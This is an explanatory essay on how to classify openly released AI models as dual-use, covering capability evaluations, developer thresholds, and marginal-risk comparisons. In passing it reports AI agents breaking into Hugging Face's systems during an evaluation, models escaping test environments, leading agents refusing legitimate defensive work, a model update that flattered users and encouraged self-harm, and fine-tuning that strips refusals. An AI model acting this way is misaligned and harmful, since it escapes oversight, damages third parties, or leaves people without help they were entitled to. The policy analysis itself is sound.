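# Classifying the dual-use risk of openly released AI models: by model or by category

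## What it means to classify an open model as dual-use

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can put to many uses, such as powering chatbots and coding assistants. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and the public can use it only through a website or programming interface. The developer of an open model publishes the model itself, so anyone can download, run and change it. Many of these models' skills are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them.

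Classifying an open model as dual-use means judging that its capabilities in some hazardous field are strong enough to call for special treatment, such as a delayed release or a government review. A misjudgment is more serious than with a closed model, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model once it is released. People disagree about how dangerous particular models are, and about whether the label should apply to a single model, the difference that its release makes, or the whole category it belongs to.

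### Weights and open release

In an open release, a developer publishes mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these parameters over many examples until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in the US Commerce Department, describes the weights as a record of what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids the cost of training, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts.

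Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but that term properly requires more. An open-weight release need include only the weights, while a fully open release also includes the training data and code and puts no limits on use. Some releases fall in between. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, came with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses. Meta's Llama models came with a restrictive licence and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. These differences matter less for misuse than for science, because a person needs only the weights to run and retrain the model.

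A developer cannot undo an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies stay in circulation. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

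Anyone who holds the weights can also modify the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, takes far less money and expertise than building one from nothing, and it lets a law firm or the speakers of a minority language adapt a model to their needs. But a user who runs the model can also leave out the filters that its developer placed around it, and further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained into it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Closed models have similar weaknesses, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and users keep finding prompts that get past refusals, but the developer of a closed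 model can respond to these problems.

The developer of an open model also cannot see what people do with it. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts, but the developer of an open model can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's hardware. This privacy is a reason for a clinic or a bank with confidential records to choose an open model, but it also means that misuse may go unnoticed by the developer. The largest models are somewhat harder to misuse because they need expensive computers, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that one capable team could strip the safeguards from a model and pass the result on to people who could not have done the work themselves.

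### How a capability evaluation works

Most evidence about hazardous skill comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a hazardous field rather than what it will agree to do. Such a test needs a set of tasks, a scoring method, and a baseline for comparison.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks drawn from known software vulnerabilities and hacking competitions. Each task has three phases: the model must first find and explain a flaw, then demonstrate that someone can trigger it, and finally produce a working attack. The model works on an isolated network with no internet access. A program marks 401 of the 1,290 phases, either by comparing the model's explanation with a hidden answer or by replaying its submission against both the faulty software and a repaired copy. The repaired copy is meant to catch false successes, since a submission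 that has the same effect on both copies has not triggered the flaw in question.

A model's test scores mean little on their own, and the choice of comparison can change how risky they look. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* reports that before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on biology troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. That small gap looks worrying, because anyone would soon be able to download a model nearly as good. But the result looks ordinary when compared with DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, two open models that performed comparably and were already available for download.

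### Capability, willingness and harm

Saebo and colleagues gave their tasks to ten models and recorded refusals as well as results. Five of the seven closed models refused every request the researchers had classed as risky, and also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and had the highest success rates, 62–68% on safe requests and 59–64% on risky ones. A model that refuses produces nothing to mark, so these success rates depend on willingness as well as skill, and the researchers attribute the open models' lead to both.

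The gap between the two causes practical problems. In July 2026, by the same account, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading AI agents to help with the defence, but the agents refused some of the critical work, even though they had the skill to do it. The company then switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

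An open model's willingness to help with harmful tasks is a poor basis for classification, because anyone with the weights can change it. Capability is more stable, but it can also change after release, since further training can add skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open models that analyse the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

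*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, explains that serious real-world harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker may also need equipment, materials and a means of distribution, and may already have tools that work better than any model. Controls on physical materials may affect the outcome more than anything in the model's weights. The guidance also warns that inexpensive early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

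Specialists do not always agree even on how far a model's answer is from harm. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to grade, on a four-level scale, how much work would remain between a successful demonstration of each flaw and a usable attack. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a flaw was safe or risky in 82% of comparisons. Capability is also only one of four considerations in the scheme of Tse and colleagues, along with the setting in which the model runs, the people who might misuse it, and society's ability to absorb the damage, so the same level of capability could be tolerable in one country or year but not in another.

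### The definition in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, established the term "dual-use foundation model" in US policy. The order applied the term to AI models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, and suit a wide range of contexts. The decisive criterion was whether a model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that could gravely endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception.

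Safeguards do not take a model out of this definition, so a developer could not escape the label by training the model to refuse. The definition also covers models that are harmless as released if someone could easily modify them into dangerous ones. This provision matters much more for open models, because anyone can try to modify them, while the developer of a closed model has some say over who does. Yet the order defined neither "easily" nor "high levels of performance", so it is unclear whether a week of work by a skilled team would count as easy. In the meantime, the order used the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which developers had to report to the government.

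President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but the U.S. AI Safety Institute had based its draft guidance of that month on the order's definition. NTIA had already used the term more loosely in its 2024 report, treating "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms while conceding that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. Used that way, the term describes a type of model and no longer indicates whether anyone has found the model dangerous.

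### Units of judgement

Suppose a company releases Heron, an open-weight chat model with no special training in biology. Heron solves 40 of the 100 tasks in a test of cyberattack skills, and in trials, novices who use it do no better than novices who don't. The company has also made Heron Code from the same base model, meaning the model as it stood after its first, broad training. Heron Code solves 65 of the tasks, and a rival's open model that is already on the internet solves 70.

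| What gets judged | What settles the matter | Verdict on Heron |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | Novices gain nothing from Heron as tested | Not dual-use |
| All models built on one base model | Heron Code, from the same base, solves 65 tasks | Dual-use |
| The release relative to others | People can already download a model that solves 70 | Not dual-use |
| A capability level | Heron passes a line that a regulator has drawn at 35 tasks | Dual-use |
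| A field, here biology | The rule covers biology models, and Heron is not one | Not dual-use |
| Openness itself | Anyone can download Heron's weights | Dual-use |

The verdicts in this example differ, even though everyone accepts the same test results, because each unit makes a different fact decisive. Judging a single version stays closest to the evidence, but outsiders may replace that version within days. Judging by the base model accounts for what they might build, but also labels some harmless versions as dual-use. Comparing the model with other releases measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do, so the verdict can change when a rival publishes something new. The last three rows are category rules, which apply to every model that shares a feature. A rule about openness requires no testing, so it cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak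 one.

Actual schemes mix these units. The 2023 order combined a capability level with a minimum size and a list of hazardous tasks, and its wording on easy modification added something close to the base model as a unit. It left openness out of the definition and addressed it in a separate section, which called for a public consultation on widely available weights. Tse and colleagues do not treat openness as hazardous in itself either. They limit their framework to open models near the frontier of capability, and want developers to assess what capabilities a well-resourced actor could elicit from the weights. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on capability in a single field. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified benchmarking process is to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models" based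 on their cyber capabilities.

### What the classification decides

Classifying a model as dual-use has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to the label. Tse and colleagues use three zones, starting with green, where the developer releases the model in full with documentation and ordinary safety practices. The developer releases a yellow model in stages, or only to vetted researchers, or through a hosted interface while considering whether to publish the weights. For a red model, the developer suspends release. Governments have a similar range of responses. NTIA considered restricting the weights of dual-use models and accepting or promoting openness, but recommended monitoring the field while building the capacity to act. Under the 2026 order, companies may choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

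*Beyond the Binary (2026)*, a policy report on open-weight AI, assigns assessing systems and defining safety thresholds to AI safety institutes, specialists and international oversight bodies, and leaves the regulation of model use to governments. In practice the developer usually decides first, because it holds the weights and chooses when to publish them. If the developer wrongly classifies a model as dual-use at that point, users lose some months of access, but the developer can reverse the decision. If it wrongly clears a model and moves it to the red zone after release, Tse and colleagues can propose only measures in the wider world, such as stronger defences, because the weights are already out.

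## The case for testing each model

People who want to judge every model on its own test results argue that openness, size and training cost are poor guides to what a model can do in a hazardous field. *Beyond the Binary* illustrates this with the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025. All ten had open weights, so a rule for all open models would treat them alike, even though some were about 400 times larger than others and their developers had different aims. One developer had apparently built a small model to get good performance at low cost, while another was working towards artificial general intelligence.

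A size limit would at least separate the largest models from the smallest, and *Beyond the Binary* accepts that much larger models are often more capable, but a size limit can't distinguish between models of the same size. Heron and Heron Code, the invented models in the previous section, share a base model and therefore a size, yet Heron Code solves many more of the cyberattack tasks. A size limit would either block both, including the one that gave novices no help, or let both through.

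Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. A hazardous model could therefore stay under a limit based on older models.

Even a rule for a single field can be too coarse, because the models within it differ. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biology. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools, such as those for engineering proteins, and found that these could not produce pandemic-level pathogens on their own. The RAND Corporation focused mainly on general language models and warned that these were fast approaching expert performance. Both concluded that misuse still took considerable expertise, but monitoring may be enough for one kind of model while the other needs earlier prevention.

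### From test scores to a release decision

To act on a model's test results, a developer needs a capability threshold, a stated level of hazardous skill at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

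Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. If the model has reached the High threshold, the panel also needs a second report on how someone could cause severe harm through the planned release, which safeguards would prevent it, and how well they work. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The panel then recommends release, more testing or different conditions, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee.

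The same thresholds apply to open and closed models, but the tests differ. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to. Publishing an existing model's weights calls for a new review if the earlier reports no longer apply. A model at High would probably have difficulty passing. OpenAI lists three arguments that could show its safeguards against misuse are sufficient: the model reliably refuses, the company catches abuse through monitoring, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these works well once anyone can download the weights.

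The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in one case, when another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk and must stay more protective than its rival. The decision then depends on the rival's release as well as on the model that OpenAI tested.

Meta announced its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Staff first choose a group of comparable models to set expectations, then test the new model before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating is high if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance, such as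 a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The rating is critical if even continuing to develop the model could contribute to such a catastrophe, or if its release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

For cybersecurity, Meta's testers let the model try each of a set of simple hacking challenges ten times, and count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and stops testing. This is a sensitive screen, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of individual tries has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats its risk as high and does not go ahead with the planned release until harder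 tests are complete. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model gets through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

Meta rates a model's risk for a particular kind of release. For a closed service, testers give the model extra tools. For open weights, they also train it further in the hazardous field to estimate the most that outsiders could get out of it. The same model could therefore be rated moderate as a closed service and high as a download. If Meta opens a model that it first released as closed, it has to update its published risk report. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so the company may soon have to update its report for the Muse Spark family.

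### Access between open and closed

A developer with worrying test results has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them secret. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, and expects that anyone will still be able to download most systems. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials the developer had checked could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. A wider group could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for experiments, without receiving its weights. Some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and most of the world would have no access to them.

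A model's tier depends on its measured risk and on the safeguards available at the time. More capable models would face stricter conditions, but better tracing or watermarking could eventually let developers openly release models that they would now restrict. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that some weights might be available only for approved uses in high-stakes fields. They admit that adapting the approach used for restricted medical databases to AI would take careful new design.

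The scheme does not specify the boundaries between tiers, so it depends on thresholds that others have yet to agree on. It also relies on every vetted recipient to keep the weights secure, because one leak would turn a restricted release into an open one.

### The same review for open and closed models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a model should not be excused from review because its developer chooses to publish its weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to the Trump administration's voluntary safety review, which apparently leaves out open models. He points to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had made a configuration error, and then altered another company's internal systems. He sees no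 sense in exempting Muse Spark 1.2 from the same testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, also got out of its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

Reviewing open models can be useful, despite the common objection that anyone can remove their safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His comparison slightly understates the risk of open models, since only the provider of a closed model can respond to misuse. He argues more convincingly that a company that downloads a model for its own work has little reason to strip the safeguards, so they can still prevent accidents. The objection also applies only to reviews of safeguards.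 Reviewers who measure capability as well can find out how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail testing. The journalist Tony Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, where most people get or run these models. That would make a banned model much less attractive to ordinary businesses, though it would do less to stop a determined group with its own computers. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and facilities, and he looks to cooperation with China to help with this.

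### Cost and expertise

A small developer may be unable to test its models thoroughly. OpenAI's deeper studies can include laboratory work in biology, and Meta needs government specialists to help it think through some threats. A start-up or university group may have no access to a laboratory or to such specialists.

Most models would not need this much work. Both companies reserve the expensive studies for models that do well on cheaper automated tests, so the developer of a weak model could usually stop early. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends that AI safety institutes write test methods, so that each developer would not have to invent its own.

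The number of models is a harder problem. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, and Özcan and colleagues report that thousands of these are versions of advanced models from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. Nobody is going to run laboratory studies on them all. The companies take shortcuts even with their own models. When OpenAI derives a model from one that fell below High, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it suspects a significant gain in capability. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications keeps the rating of the original. These shortcuts are sensible, but they judge a family of models by one of its members instead of testing each model.

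### Developers as their own examiners

Developers also have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. At OpenAI, company leaders review the evidence, and outside evaluators test for hazardous capabilities only if the company thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible". At Meta, the two executives who rate a model can also approve its release. It can also be hard to tell who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

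Standards also vary between companies. In its survey of developers, *Beyond the Binary* found that Mistral had published a system for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. Meta had released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against its own framework. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek had released an open model, an updated R1, that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so the updated R1 may not have been as dangerous, but the two companies had applied very different levels of caution. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks of the release, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba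 released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

Publishing test results would help with the conflict of interest. Meta now promises a report on every frontier release, open or closed, with its test methods, results and reasons for going ahead, although it may withhold trade secrets. Outsiders can also test an open model themselves, but only once it is too late to stop the release. An independent review before release, such as the one MacCarthy wants, would address the conflict more directly, and the reviewers could still judge models one at a time.

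### Room for judgement

The wording of a threshold can leave a developer a lot of freedom. OpenAI's thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful" assistance and "reasonably hardened" targets, and its panel combines test scores with other evidence to reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version an improvement but "underspecified", partly because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

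A test only approximates a real attack, so some judgement is unavoidable. A cautious developer can treat doubtful cases as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI describes doing this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. It took a similar approach to Astra, a model it was still developing in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber skill, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. In September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

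The Astra case also shows how a threshold can shift as a model reaches it. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI was only then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders had no standard published in advance for judging whether the new safeguards were adequate.

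Numbers like Meta's 75% leave less room for this, but they mostly apply to the first screening. For later stages, Meta gives examples instead of fixed rules. Its biology example is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around refusals. Both figures depend on refusals, so a model could meet them and still be unsafe to release with open weights.

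## The case for comparing each release with what is already available

Supporters of a marginal-risk test want developers to evaluate their models, but they think a score is misleading by itself. A model that gives accurate information about pandemic viruses would look hazardous in a test. If the same information is on Wikipedia, withholding the model would inconvenience honest users and barely hinder an attacker. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) compare open models with closed models and older technologies, such as web search, to see how much risk of misuse the open models add. They think the dispute over open models became heated partly because each study left out different parts of this comparison.

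Comparisons are also easier to make than estimates of total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can say with much confidence how likely a model is to cause one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that testers can still compare the model with something else. They consider such comparisons sensible in general but object to some that companies make.

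### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. They tried it on two kinds of misuse: finding software flaws automatically, and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

The analyst starts by naming the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, some of them free, and people had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images. Finally, the analyst examines existing defences. Software companies search their own code for flaws and pay outsiders to report them. Social media platforms could take fake images down, but defences against these images were weaker because the software for making them ran on ordinary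 computers and had spread widely.

The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a provider can't easily tell an attacker from an engineer who is checking code. The evidence was much stronger for images. People were fine-tuning open models to depict particular individuals, others could then use those models without technical skill, and there were already victims.

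The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Models that find software flaws also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Image models could run on a phone, so nobody could realistically stop them from circulating, but it was feasible to crack down on versions made for abuse. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in models would not dramatically favour attackers.

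They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so the method does not always favour openness. It can also identify dangers that a size limit misses. NTIA noted that the models used to make such images were well below the 2023 order's minimum size. But the conclusion about software flaws applied to the models of February 2024. Open models have since had strong results in CyberDualEval, so reaching the same conclusion now would need new evidence.

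### Gaps in the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, had completed all the steps. Four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk. A study of disinformation, for example, showed that models made false content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it through accounts that platforms might ban, which was probably larger. A biosecurity study described how untrained people might obtain pandemic viruses with a model's help, but did not compare this with what they could find online.

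Because of these gaps, the studies had not shown that risk increased or that any increase was small, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps do not make the studies wrong. While the research is incomplete, people who want proof of added risk before restricting a release will therefore allow most models, and people who want proof of safety will block most of them. Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete method for deciding on releases, since it does not settle who should bear the burden of proof, weigh a release's benefits against its risks, or cover unforeseen dangers.

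Progress since then has been slow. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still lacked a systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

### NTIA's recommendation to monitor

NTIA based its July 2024 report to the president on marginal risk. Most commenters on the approach supported it, including Meta and Microsoft, which had a commercial interest, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats.

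NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. Future open models must also add to the risk from open models that people can already download. These conditions are hard to meet together, but NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

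The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, or to rule out restrictions in the future. Most research covered models that were already public, so it said little about what the next release might add. NTIA saw that this could continue, with evidence of a danger arriving only after the dangerous model. It therefore recommended that the government monitor the field and prepare to act, in three stages:

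- Collect evidence. Agencies would support research, encourage or require audits, and draw up a list of possible dangers, each with warning signs and a threshold for action.
- Evaluate it. Agencies would track how long open models took to match new capabilities in closed ones. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before any open model has the capability.
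- Act on it. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to some models or take other measures, such as controlling physical materials.

NTIA illustrated this with a grid for weapons. Its two axes are how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, they could choose not to act.

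NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks. About six months later, President Trump revoked the order that commissioned the report. The cyber testing in his June 2026 order resembles part of the proposal but apparently leaves out open models.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the invented company from the first section wants to release Heron Code, which solves 65 of 100 cyberattack tasks. A reviewer will object if this is more than 30 tasks above the baseline, so the decision depends on which baseline the reviewer uses.

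| Baseline | Tasks solved | Added by Heron Code | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No AI, only the tools of 2021 | 25 | 40 | Object |
| Today's search engines and other non-AI tools | 40 | 25 | Allow |
| Best open model already available | 70 | 0 | Allow |
| Best closed model, if its safeguards work | 30 | 35 | Object |
| Best closed model, if attackers get past its safeguards | 85 | 0 | Allow |

The last two rows describe the same closed model. The model's skill matters less here than how much of it an attacker can use, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Under NTIA's conditions, Heron Code adds no marginal risk because people can already download a stronger open model.

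*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, reviews developers' safety policies and separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers did not consistently say which they used. OpenAI uses both kinds in one document. Its biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so newer AI models do not make the test easier to pass. But the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release takes those newer models into account. Özcan and colleagues criticise the company's approach to releasing gpt-oss for relying on "a moving target".

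Tse and colleagues compare open models with the closed frontier, meaning the most capable closed models. An open model that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model level with it would go through standard tests, and one well below it would need only simplified checks. This saves effort on weak models, but being below the frontier becomes less reassuring as the frontier advances. An open model could be well behind Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, and still give an attacker serious help. Tse and colleagues also caution that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could do after others have fine-tuned it.

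### How small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can happen even if the risk added by each release seems acceptable.

Suppose the best open model solves 40 of the 100 tasks, and experts think a model that solves 60 would give attackers serious help. A rule allows each new open model to solve up to five more tasks than the best one already available. Developers use the full allowance every time, and a new model comes out every two months.

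| Months from start | Tasks solved | Above the previous best | Above the starting point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| 12 | 70 | 5 | 30 |

Open models reach the experts' danger level after eight months, even though everyone has obeyed the rule. A developer that went straight from 40 to 70 would have broken it, although people would have ended up with the same model. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the same point about developers who take smaller steps at the same overall pace. It adds that the total rises faster with more developers, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. This applies when each company builds on the others' progress. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, the best available model improves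 only once.

The numbers in the table measure skill, and harm may not rise in proportion. Several releases might each add five tasks with little effect before another five supply the one step an attacker was missing. Defences may also improve during the year, so a 30-task rise could add less danger than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their framework for this reason. But defenders need time to respond, and the rule in the example does not guarantee it.

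A regulator could stop the drift by comparing every release with the models available on one fixed date. If the five-task limit always applied to the original score of 40, no model could score above 45. That may be too strict, so the regulator could instead cap the total rise at, say, 15 tasks, which would allow the first three releases but not the fourth. The forum post suggests limiting the rate of increase, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. With a limit of 10 tasks a year, open models would take two years to reach 60 instead of eight months. Defenders would have more time, but scores would still rise.

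A fixed limit is hard to maintain if some developers ignore it. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that solves 70 tasks while everyone else is capped at 55. Blocking a domestic model that solves 60 would then do little for safety, because attackers could use the stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in a 2025 report that fixed standards, though clear and consistent, could hold back developers whose competitors take fewer precautions. Moving baselines avoid this problem but allow what the Forum calls "risk creep".

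A regulator could combine the two approaches by blocking a model only if it exceeds both the cap and the best open model available. In this example, the model that solves 60 could be released, but one that solves 75 could not. This would stop law-abiding developers from further raising the level of openly available capability, though the least cautious developer could still set that level.

### Pointing to a less careful rival

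Developers can also use marginal risk to excuse lower standards. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published company frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said it might relax the security around a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security had similar capabilities. Microsoft's baseline for comparison included existing open-weight models.

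OpenAI's clause drew public criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The company argues that a rival's release raises the existing danger and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. It promises to confirm rigorously that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected before changing anything.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement reliably. Companies have trouble measuring their own models, and may know little about a competitor's safeguards. Even if a company gets both right, it can lower its safeguards without raising the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. A well-known company's model might attract people who had never heard of the alternative.

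A company can check a rival's open model more easily than a closed one, because it can download the weights and test them. But if it responds by publishing its own weights, it cannot correct a mistake the way it could with a closed model, by restoring the filters.

Other industries use comparisons too, usually to keep standards up. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rival clauses do the opposite, because they let the least responsible company lower the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline would find it hard to persuade a regulator that it needs fewer safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

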